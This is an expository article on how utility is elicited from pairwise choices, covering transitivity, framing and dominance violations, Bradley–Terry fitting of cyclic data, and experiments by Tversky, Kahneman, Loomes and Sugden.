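# Framing effects and non-transitive preferences in eliciting utility from pairwise comparisons

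## What pairwise choices must satisfy to yield a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Researchers cannot measure these numbers directly, so they ask the person to choose between two options, repeat this over many pairs, and find a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Economists mostly use gambles as the options, and AI developers use responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, lists studies of soft drinks, unpleasant sounds and facial attractiveness, and says the method is popular partly because people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list.

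Pairwise choices yield a utility function only if they are consistent. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C must not choose C over A. Choices must also favour a plainly better gamble over a plainly worse one, and stay the same when the options are reworded. Experiments since 1969 have found people violating each condition. Researchers disagree about whether the violations are a real feature of preference, an effect of how the options were presented, or random error. Much of that dispute depends on which condition a given choice has broken, so the conditions need exact definitions.

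### The conditions on choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone judges X better than Y. A choice is evidence of that judgement, but it can mislead, because the person may have misread the question or just taken whichever option came first. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental judgements, but most economists have not followed him.

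One gamble, G, is enough to illustrate the conditions. A bag holds ten balls, three of them red. A person draws one without looking and wins $20 if it is red and nothing otherwise.

Completeness requires that for any two options, the person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Someone with complete preferences can, for example, compare G with $5 in cash. The Stanford entry mentions a harder case, in which a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An experiment that forces a choice hides such a gap, because a person who cannot compare the options must still pick one, and the recorded choice looks the same as one that reflects a preference.

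Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she takes G over $5 and $5 over a paperback, she should take G over the paperback. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity and is called a cycle. A cycle can arise even when there is a sensible reason for each choice. The Stanford entry retells an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. For any two boxes, the buyer finds two of the colours equally attractive and chooses by the third. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green one than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue one than box 1, so the buyer chooses box 1 over box 2, box 2 over box 3 and box 3 over box 1.

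Monotonicity, or dominance, requires the person to choose a gamble over any other gamble it dominates. One gamble dominates another, in the sense economists call first-order stochastic dominance, if it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. For example, replacing a white ball in the bag with a fourth red one, or raising the prize to $25, creates a gamble that dominates G.

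Independence of description requires a person to make the same choice however the options are worded. For example, "three chances in ten of winning $20" and "seven chances in ten of winning nothing, otherwise $20" describe the same gamble, G. A framing effect occurs when a change of wording alone changes the choice.

Coalescing applies the same idea to how a gamble is laid out. If one of the three red balls is painted orange and its prize stays at $20, the gamble has three branches: a 20% chance of $20 on red, a 10% chance of $20 on orange, and a 70% chance of nothing. Under the rule of coalescing, merging two branches with the same outcome by adding their probabilities should not change preferences. A person who takes $5 over the original bag but takes the repainted bag over $5 breaks this rule. Such a violation is called an event-splitting effect, and experiments in the 1990s made it central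 to the argument about cycles.

Standard theory rarely includes coalescing among its axioms, because the definition of a gamble already implies it. For example, the monograph *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. Under that definition the plain bag and the repainted bag are the same prospect, so the theory cannot represent a person who treats them differently. Participants in an experiment, however, see only descriptions of a distribution, in words, tables or coloured balls.

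### From a ranking to a scale

On a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are all that is required for a utility function to exist. One such function assigns each option the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. With G preferred to $5 and $5 to the paperback, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1. If the person finds A at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower than B's. If she strictly prefers A, its count is higher, because it includes A and B's count does not. A cycle rules out any utility function, because the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

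If the set of options is infinite, complete and transitive preferences may not be enough to yield a utility function. For example, someone who ranks bundles of two continuously divisible goods by the amount of the first, and uses the second only to break ties, has such preferences, but no utility function can represent them. This problem rarely arises in experiments because they use finite lists of options.

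The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are an ordinal utility. They give only the ranking, so 100, 2 and 1 would do equally well. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should keep to rankings because nobody had an accurate way to measure more. A cardinal utility also makes ratios of utility differences meaningful, much as the gap between 41°C and 43°C on a thermometer equals the gap between 27°C and 29°C. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, recovered such a scale by asking people about gambles.

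Their route requires two further axioms on top of completeness and transitivity. One is independence, which despite its name has nothing to do with description: a person who prefers X to Y must also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical. The other is continuity. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z must be better than Y and some other gamble between them worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out these four axioms as sufficient for expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Under the theory a person ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. For the bag this is

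U(G) = 0.3 × u($20) + 0.7 × u($0).

An experimenter may set u($0) to 0 and u($20) to 1, which gives G a utility of 0.3. If the person is indifferent between G and $5 in cash, then u($5) is also 0.3. If the bag needs six red balls to make her indifferent between it and $10, then u($10) is 0.6. The steps from $0 to $5 and from $5 to $10 are therefore equal in utility, which a ranking of cash amounts could not have shown. Doubling every utility and adding seven would keep the two steps equal.

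The example also shows that the measured utility can depend on how a gamble is described. Suppose the same person is indifferent between $5 and a bag with only one red and one orange winning ball, because two kinds of winning ball look better to her than one. The procedure then gives 0.2 for u($5), whereas it gives 0.3 when the winning balls are all red. Neither number is a better measure of her utility. Monotonicity is useful for testing expected utility. It follows from the theory whenever more money has more utility, so a person who picks a dominated gamble has departed from the theory whatever the shape of her utility function. An experimenter can test for this without estimating the function first.

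### The money-pump argument

Some also defend transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and their best-known argument is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less. The main reply is that a collector who knows the dealer's plan would stop at C, which she prefers to A, because she sees that taking B leads to buying back A.

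*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this reply by reordering the offers. The dealer first offers to let her keep A for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C. She knows she would accept C at the last offer, so she would accept B at the one before it. Her first choice is therefore between B and keeping A for a fee. She prefers A even with the fee, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, favour pumps in which each prescribed move ends the game, because these do not assume that she would still trust her own rationality after an irrational step. It remains doubtful whether the argument works against people who settle on a plan and stick to it, and *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being open to exploitation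 proves irrationality. Measurement does not depend on this debate, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences, even reasonable ones.

### When the same person answers differently

People who face the same pair twice often choose differently the second time, but transitivity as defined above contains no probabilities. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) describes this mismatch as a long-standing difficulty in testing transitivity. Researchers therefore work with choice rates, where P(A over B) is the probability that a person chooses A when offered A and B.

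Two models turn such rates into scores, and in both the rate depends only on the gap between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))].

The Thurstone model uses a normal curve, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B)).

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are both random utility models. Each option's utility varies randomly from one choice to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Normally distributed variation gives Thurstone's curve, and independent variation with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape, gives Bradley and Terry's. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the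 other. If a person chooses one option 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39.

Cattelan illustrates the Thurstone model with 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 choices to 91, with 26 students undecided. With Stockholm fixed at zero, the fitted scores are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The difference of 0.421 implies a probability of Φ(0.421), or 66%, that London is preferred to Paris. Barcelona's fitted score (0.333) is slightly higher than St. Gallen's (0.325), although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134. The difference in scores is well within the standard errors, but a fitted score summarises all of an option's comparisons and can therefore disagree with a particular one.

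These scores have two limits even when the model holds. First, they have no natural zero, so, as Cattelan notes, two people can make identical choices while one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes all of it. Second, the size of the gaps between scores depends on the chosen curve. A 99% rate corresponds to a gap 3.3 times as wide as an 80% rate under Bradley–Terry, and 2.8 times as wide under Thurstone. The spacing therefore comes from an assumption about noise, even though the scores look cardinal. The utility of $5 in the bag example came instead from trade-offs between gambles.

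Transitivity has several counterparts for choice rates. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A then beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of the two, so with rates of 80% and 70%, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. Song and colleagues state that the weak condition holds exactly when some utility function puts A at least as high as B whenever A wins at least half of their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both imply the strong condition. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that in Bradley–Terry, the A–B and B–C rates also fix the A–C rate. The odds multiply, so rates of 80% and 70%, with odds of 4 and 7/3, give odds of 28/3 and a rate of about 90.3%.

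The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than weak transitivity, so it can misrank options when choices satisfy only weak transitivity. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so an ordinal utility exists, and it ranks A first because A wins both of its comparisons. With 100 questions on each pair, A collects 110 wins and B collects 135, because B beats C so often. Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins when every pair comes up equally often, so it puts B first and predicts that B beats A 59% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a similar case, in which every majority favours the better option but the fitted ranking is still wrong.

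### A cycle at 80 percent

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. A then beats C only 20% of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. It also violates the triangle inequality, a condition that later work used to separate real cycles from random error. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the rates if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. Here they sum to 3 ln 4, about 4.16, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit.

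Fitting software returns scores even when preferences are cyclic. With 100 questions on each pair, every option wins 80 times against one rival and 20 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical condition for a unique best fit: however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. The cycle meets this condition, so it has a unique best fit. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, so it must also leave the fit unchanged, which means the three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair and misses each true rate by 30 percentage points. A person who tossed a coin at every question would get the same three scores, sampling noise aside, so one cannot tell firm cyclic preferences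 from complete indifference by looking only at the scores.

Suppose instead that the researcher asks only about A–B and B–C. Both rates are 80%, so each score gap is ln 4 and the gap between A and C is 2 ln 4, or ln 16. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time, but the true rate is 20%. Thurstone's curve does no better, predicting 95%. The observed data cannot reveal this error, because two score gaps can always match two rates exactly. A perfect fit therefore does not show that the person has a utility function, and in this case no utility function describes their choices over the three options.

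For designs between these two, the answer depends on the sampling plan. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry procedure finds the closest approximation to the true rates that the model allows, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In the long run, the weights make no difference if scores can match the rates exactly; otherwise, they determine how the error is distributed across pairs. The calculation gives the following results for the 80% cycle.

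| Questions on A–C, relative to each other pair | Score gap, A to B and B to C | Predicted rate, A over C | True rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Half as many | 0.31 | 65% | 20% |
| A tenth as many | 1.00 | 88% | 20% |
| None | 1.39 | 94% | 20% |

The rows describe the same person and differ only in the researcher's schedule of questions, which changes the inferred utilities from three-way indifference to a strong preference for A.

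Some statisticians keep the cycle in the model. *Modelling intransitivity* adds a term for each pair, equal to the difference between the true log odds and the Bradley–Terry log odds. In the balanced design, this term is ln 4 in size for every pair, and the scores contribute nothing. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) argues that fitting Bradley–Terry to cyclic data gives a distorted baseline, so it instead splits the log odds into a consistent ranking and a cyclic remainder. Both approaches need data on choices between A and C, because without it any claim about that pair comes from the model's assumptions.

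## The first systematic violations, 1969 to 1986

By 1969 at least seven experiments had tested whether people's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and none had found a significant violation. The psychologist Amos Tversky suspected that they had missed violations because they mostly asked about many options a few times each, with no theory of which options would produce a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, started from a rule of choice that leads to cycles, built five gambles around it, and asked a few people about each pair 20 times. He wanted to show only that an experimenter could produce cycles reliably, not that preferences are cyclic in general.

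### A rule that ignores small differences

Someone who follows the rule first compares two options on the more important attribute. If the difference exceeds some threshold, she chooses on that attribute. Otherwise she chooses on the other one. Tversky called this a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so he ignores gaps of less than three points and hires the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair differs by only two points and he goes by experience. But he prefers the third to the first, because their IQs differ by four points.

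The five gambles apply the same idea to money. Each pays a prize with some chance and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list takes 25 cents off the prize and adds about four percentage points to the chance of winning. Tversky printed the prize on a card as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so participants could compare prizes more easily than chances. He expected some of them to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but to notice the difference of 4/24 between a and e and choose e. These choices form a cycle, which occurs if the largest difference a participant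 overlooks is at least 1/24 and below 4/24.

Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. He kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. In each of five weekly sessions, these students chose four times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. Tversky mixed in pairs of unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, each student played the gamble they had chosen on one of the trials, and the winnings were their only payment.

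The table gives the percentage of the 20 trials on which each student chose the gamble with the larger prize.

| Student | a over b | b over c | c over d | d over e | a over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 85 | 5 |
| 5 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 20 |
| 7 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
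| 8 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 85 |

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected it at the 5% level for five of them. The same kind of test rejected the semiorder for only one student, number 8, who mostly chose the larger prize even between a and e. The violations were also in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random slips should have produced cycles in both directions equally often.

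Student 1's majority choices match a semiorder on all ten pairs, with a threshold between 2/24 and 3/24. But the choice rates change more gradually than a fixed threshold would imply. The student chose the gamble with the larger prize 81% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 65% at two steps, about 43% at three and 15% at four. Either the threshold moved from trial to trial or the student gave small differences a little weight instead of none.

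Bradley–Terry scores would hide nearly all of this intransitivity. Across all pairs, student 1 chose b 43 times out of 80, a 41 times, e 40, d 39 and c 37. The fitted scores are therefore almost equal, and the model predicts a choice rate between 44% and 56% for every pair. If the model were fitted to the four neighbouring pairs alone, it would give odds of about 385 to 1 in favour of a over e, although the student chose e over a on 17 of 20 trials.

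Tversky picked these eight students because they had already shown the pattern, so their results are weak evidence of how common it is. A separate session with 36 other undergraduates is better evidence. With the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion, compared with 6 when Tversky doubled the steps in probability and 8 when he cut the steps in prize to ten cents. The cycles therefore depend on spacing, as the semiorder implies, although three repetitions per pair are too few to distinguish a stable cycle from a couple of errors. Later researchers questioned the main result too. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found most data of this kind consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, found very few repeated cycles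 among hundreds of people who faced the same gambles.

The students' accounts fit the semiorder better than they fit random error. Student 4 told Tversky that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were nearly alike and the higher probability when they were far apart. He did not think this would make his choices intransitive, but was not sure. For a second experiment, on college applicants, Tversky screened 36 students in a similar way, kept 15, and fitted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, against an expected 20% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under the semiorder. This experiment is weaker evidence that people adopt the rule unprompted, because Tversky told the students in the instructions that intellectual ability would matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

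Cycles do not require anyone to ignore information. Tversky showed this with a more general model, in which a person compares two options attribute by attribute and adds up the advantages. With two attributes, x is preferred to y if

φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + φ₂[u₂(x₂) − u₂(y₂)] > 0,

where u₁ and u₂ give the subjective value of each attribute, and φ₁ and φ₂ turn a difference in value into an advantage or a disadvantage. If both φ functions are straight lines, the sum separates into one total for x and another for y, and these totals are a utility function. The semiorder is an extreme case in which φ₁ is zero for every small difference. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, preferences in this model are transitive only if every φ is a straight line. With two attributes, φ₁ and φ₂ may curve, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units. A person can therefore weigh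 every difference and still end up in a cycle. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, were still comparing explanations in which attributes trade off with ones in which they do not.

Tversky also expected the display to affect which method people use. Someone who sees one option at a time is more likely to give each an overall value, while someone who sees the options lined up by attribute is more likely to compare differences. He doubted that the second method was irrational. Comparing one attribute at a time is easier, and it usually gives a good approximation to what a person wants unless the options are designed to exploit it, as Tversky's were.

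### Prospect theory and the editing step

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave every gamble a value of its own, which would normally rule out cycles. They also assumed that people simplify gambles before valuing them, and this preliminary step lets cycles back in. The value of a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

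Here v is the subjective value of a gain or loss, measured from a reference point that is usually the person's current wealth, and π(p) is a decision weight that replaces the probability p. For small probabilities, π(p) is greater than p. Halving a small probability also reduces its weight by less than half, so two small branches together can get more weight than one branch with the same total probability.

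Such weights can favour a dominated gamble. Consider a plain lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100, and a split ticket with a 5% chance of $100 and another 5% chance of $99. The plain ticket dominates the split one, which pays a dollar less on half of the winning chances. Suppose a 10% chance has a weight of 0.13 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.08, and let v equal the dollar amount. The plain ticket is then worth 0.13 × 100, or 13, while the split ticket is worth 0.08 × 100 + 0.08 × 99, or 15.92.

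Choosing the numbers more carefully does not solve the problem, because *Prospect Theory* proves that some pair of gambles like this one must exist unless π is essentially a straight line. A straight line takes the theory back to weighting by probability. Starmer (2000), reviewing alternatives to expected utility theory, credits Peter Fishburn with noticing the problem in 1978 and reports that theorists widely regarded it as fatal. Starmer's example compares a sure sum with a gamble that pays either the same sum or slightly more. If the two decision weights add to less than 1, the person rejects the gamble even though it cannot pay less. The 1979 theory avoids this case with a separate equation for gambles that always pay a gain. The equation counts the smaller gain in full and weights only the possible extra. It does not apply to the two tickets, because either can pay nothing.

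Kahneman and Tversky handled the remaining cases by assuming that people edit gambles before valuing them. They merge branches with identical outcomes, round off awkward numbers, and drop any option they see is dominated. Merging does not apply to the tickets because $99 and $100 are different outcomes. But someone who sees both tickets together notices that the plain one dominates and takes it without working out V.

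Suppose there is a third option, $14 in cash, which is worth 14. The person prefers the cash to the plain ticket, which is worth 13, and prefers the split ticket, which is worth 15.92, to the cash. Neither comparison contains a dominated option, so the editing step has nothing to remove. But when offered the two tickets, the person takes the plain one, so the three preferences form a cycle.

*Prospect Theory* acknowledges that the theory permits such triples. They arise because V is assigned to each gamble separately, while dominance depends on comparing two gambles. The split ticket loses to the plain ticket in a direct comparison but keeps its inflated value in every other comparison. Starmer later tested for such a cycle in *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999). Many economists preferred to fix the weighting by applying it to cumulative probabilities, an approach Tversky and Kahneman adopted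 in cumulative prospect theory (1992).

The editing step also makes choices depend on the order in which people simplify. In one example from *Prospect Theory*, the first gamble offers a 20% chance of 500 and a 49% chance of 101, and the second offers a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. The first dominates the second, but this is hard to see because the second offers a slightly better chance of its smaller prize. If a person first rounds the smaller prize in each gamble to an even chance of 100, the dominance becomes obvious. Kahneman and Tversky left open how the display determines this order, and discussed only problems where they thought the order would not matter.

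### The marble lotteries

The editing step implies that people will avoid a dominated option only when they can see that it is dominated. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) by describing one pair of lotteries in two ways. In each lottery, the colour of a marble drawn from a box determines what the participant wins or loses. One group of 88 people chose between the lotteries described as A and B, and another group of 124 chose between the same two lotteries described as C and D.

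| Colour | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90%: $0 | 90%: $0 | 90%: $0 | 90%: $0 |
| Red | 6%: win $45 | 6%: win $45 | 6%: win $45 | 7%: win $45 |
| Green | 1%: win $30 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $10 |
| Blue | 1%: lose $15 | 1%: lose $10 | none | none |
| Yellow | 2%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 | 3%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |

Anyone who reads A and B colour by colour can see that B dominates A. B pays $15 more on green and loses $5 less on blue, and the other three colours give the same result in both. All 88 people chose B.

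Tversky and Kahneman made C from A by merging the blue and yellow marbles, since both lose $15. They made D from B by merging red and green, since both win $45, and then used green for the marble that loses $10. D therefore dominates C as B dominates A, and its expected value is 20 cents higher. Yet 58% of the second group chose C. The experimenters had told this group that one in ten of them would play for real money. In answer to another question, most of the group also put a higher cash value on C than on D.

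C looks better for two reasons. Green wins $30 in C but loses $10 in D, so a colour-by-colour comparison no longer favours D on every colour. C also has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has the reverse.

Separate decision weights can produce the same choice. C's advantage is a 1% branch worth $40 more than the matching branch in D. D's advantages are one more percentage point on winning $45 and one less on losing $15, together worth $60. With true probabilities, D has the larger total advantage. Suppose instead that a 1% branch has a weight of 0.03, but one more point on an existing branch adds only 0.01. Taking v as the dollar amount again, C is chosen because its advantage is 0.03 × 40, or 1.2, while D's is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6.

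The same weights favour B over A if the person leaves the branches unmerged, because B is better on two 1% branches and equal on the rest. The unanimous choice of B could therefore mean that people looked for a dominated option, as Tversky and Kahneman believed, or only that they weighted the branches as printed. Under the 1979 theory the order of editing matters again, because anyone who merged identical outcomes first would turn A into C and B into D. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people commonly merge branches only after failing to find a dominated option.

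They also found that people chose dominated options even when no branches were merged. In one problem, 150 people made two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. This combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles, people always chose the better one.

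The economist Mark Machina had called prospect theory unacceptable as a description of behaviour because it implies violations of dominance. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do violate dominance, as they did in these problems. They concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they ought to choose.

The marble lotteries are a more serious problem for measuring utility than a cycle is. Let U be any function that gives a lottery a number based only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A and C have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so U(A) = U(C), and likewise U(B) = U(D). Choosing B over A therefore requires U(B) > U(A), while choosing C over D requires U(A) > U(B). No U can satisfy both, whether it uses true probabilities or decision weights, and however it values money.

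Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any one person reversing a choice. Random error still cannot explain the results. Everyone chose the dominating lottery in the first version and only 42% did in the second, but a random utility model based only on outcomes and probabilities must predict the same rate for both, apart from sampling noise. A model that scores pairs of lotteries instead of single ones, as a model of cycles might, makes the same prediction if its scores also depend only on these, because A and B are then the same pair as C and D.

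A researcher could still fit the majority choices by scoring each of the four descriptions separately, with B above A and C above D, but the scores would measure the printed descriptions rather than the lotteries they describe.

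## Regret theory and predicted cycles, 1982 to 1991

Regret theory scores pairs of options instead of single ones, and it predicts the direction in which a person's choices will cycle. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it in 1982, and David Bell published a similar theory the same year. Bell suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that expected utility theory may seem to fail because it describes outcomes only in money. Someone who learns that another choice would have paid more can feel a loss beyond the money, and may accept a lower expected payoff to avoid that feeling. How much an option is worth to her then depends on what she turns down.

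### The rule

The theory describes an option by what it pays in each possible event, such as the drawing of a particular range of numbered tickets. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, set out a general version. In this version a function Φ(x, y) gives the net advantage of receiving x when the other option would have paid y. If event 1 has probability p₁ and pays a₁ under A and b₁ under B, and so on for the other events, the person chooses A over B when

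p₁Φ(a₁, b₁) + p₂Φ(a₂, b₂) + … + pₙΦ(aₙ, bₙ) > 0.

Φ must meet three conditions:

- It is skew-symmetric, meaning Φ(x, y) = −Φ(y, x). The advantage of £8 over £4 is exactly as large as the disadvantage of £4 against £8.
- It increases with x, so receiving more money is always a larger advantage.
- It satisfies regret aversion: whenever x > y > z, Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z). One large difference between outcomes weighs more than the two smaller differences that make it up.

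In expected utility theory, the inequality in the last condition becomes an equality. If Φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the sum separates into A's expected utility minus B's, and the person chooses the option with the higher expected utility. Regret aversion prevents this separation. Regret theory closely resembles Tversky's additive difference model of 1969, which adds up advantages across attributes instead of events.

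### A cycle worked through

Suppose a person holds one of 100 numbered tickets and chooses between two of these options at a time.

| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

The three options form a standard triple, ranging from a large, unlikely prize under A to a small, likely one under C. The winning events are nested, so every ticket that wins under A also wins under B, and every ticket that wins under B also wins under C.

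Let u(x) = x^0.8, so that £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of about 3.03, 5.28 and 10.10. To get Φ, raise each difference in utility to the power 1.5 and keep its sign. The power makes large differences count for more than their size, which is regret aversion. The three sums, calculated before rounding, are:

- B over A: 0.3 × 5.28^1.5 − 0.3 × 4.82^1.5 ≈ 0.46
- C over B: 0.4 × 3.03^1.5 − 0.6 × 2.25^1.5 ≈ 0.09
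- A over C: 0.3 × 7.07^1.5 − 0.7 × 3.03^1.5 ≈ 1.94

All three are positive, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Without the power of 1.5, the same person would follow expected utility and rank B first, with C slightly ahead of A. The power gives the chance of £18 instead of £4 enough extra weight to put A well ahead of C. It also makes C's advantage over B on the 40 tickets where B pays nothing narrowly outweigh its disadvantage on the other 60.

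Adding the three sums shows why the opposite cycle cannot occur. On tickets 61–100 the terms cancel, which leaves

0.3[Φ(18, 4) − Φ(18, 8) − Φ(8, 4)] + 0.3[Φ(8, 0) − Φ(8, 4) − Φ(4, 0)].

Regret aversion makes both brackets positive, so the total is positive for any Φ that meets the conditions. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A would require all three sums to be zero or negative, which is impossible. The theory permits all six transitive rankings of these options and one of the two possible cycles. If cycles came only from errors with no directional bias, both kinds should be equally common. An experimenter can therefore test regret theory against this explanation by counting the cycles in each direction.

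The predicted cycle depends on which tickets win for each gamble. Suppose A pays its £18 on tickets 71–100 instead of 1–30. A's prize and chance of winning stay the same, as do the comparisons between A and C and between C and B. But A and B now never win on the same ticket. The sum for B over A falls to about −2.35, so the person prefers A to B and has a consistent ranking of A, C, B. Regret theory thus drops the assumption that a gamble is fully described by its probability distribution over outcomes.

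### Preference reversals

Loomes and Sugden thought regret could explain preference reversal, which psychologists had discovered in 1971. In the standard experiment, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and also put a cash value on each. Many choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher value on the one with the larger prize, and far fewer do the opposite.

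In the worked example, B and A are bets of these two kinds, and C is a sure £4. Someone with the predicted cycle prefers A to C and C to B, so she must value A at more than £4 and B at less, yet she chooses B over A. Regret theory excludes the opposite cycle, so it also excludes the opposite reversal for bets laid out this way.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein explained preference reversal differently, arguing that people think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, tested the two explanations by leaving out the pricing. They found that choices alone could reproduce the reversals, which a difference between pricing and choosing cannot explain.

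Other economists had meanwhile questioned the experimental methods. Experimenters usually elicited a bet's value by asking for a minimum selling price and then drawing a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the person received the offer; otherwise she played the bet. A person who follows expected utility theory does best by stating the bet's true value to her. Karni and Safra, and separately Segal, showed that someone who departs from the theory might state a different price even if her preferences are transitive. Holt objected to paying people for one randomly drawn question, because they might treat the whole session as a single large lottery instead of answering each question on its own.

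### The 1991 experiment

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment to withstand all these objections. They asked only for choices, so no one had to state a price. In answer to Holt, they pointed out that a person who follows the predicted cycle chooses B, C and A in turn, while a person who follows the opposite cycle chooses A, B and C. In a session of 20 questions, either pattern gives each option one chance in 20 of being played. So a person who sees the session as one lottery, and has transitive preferences over such lotteries, has no reason to favour one cycle over the other.

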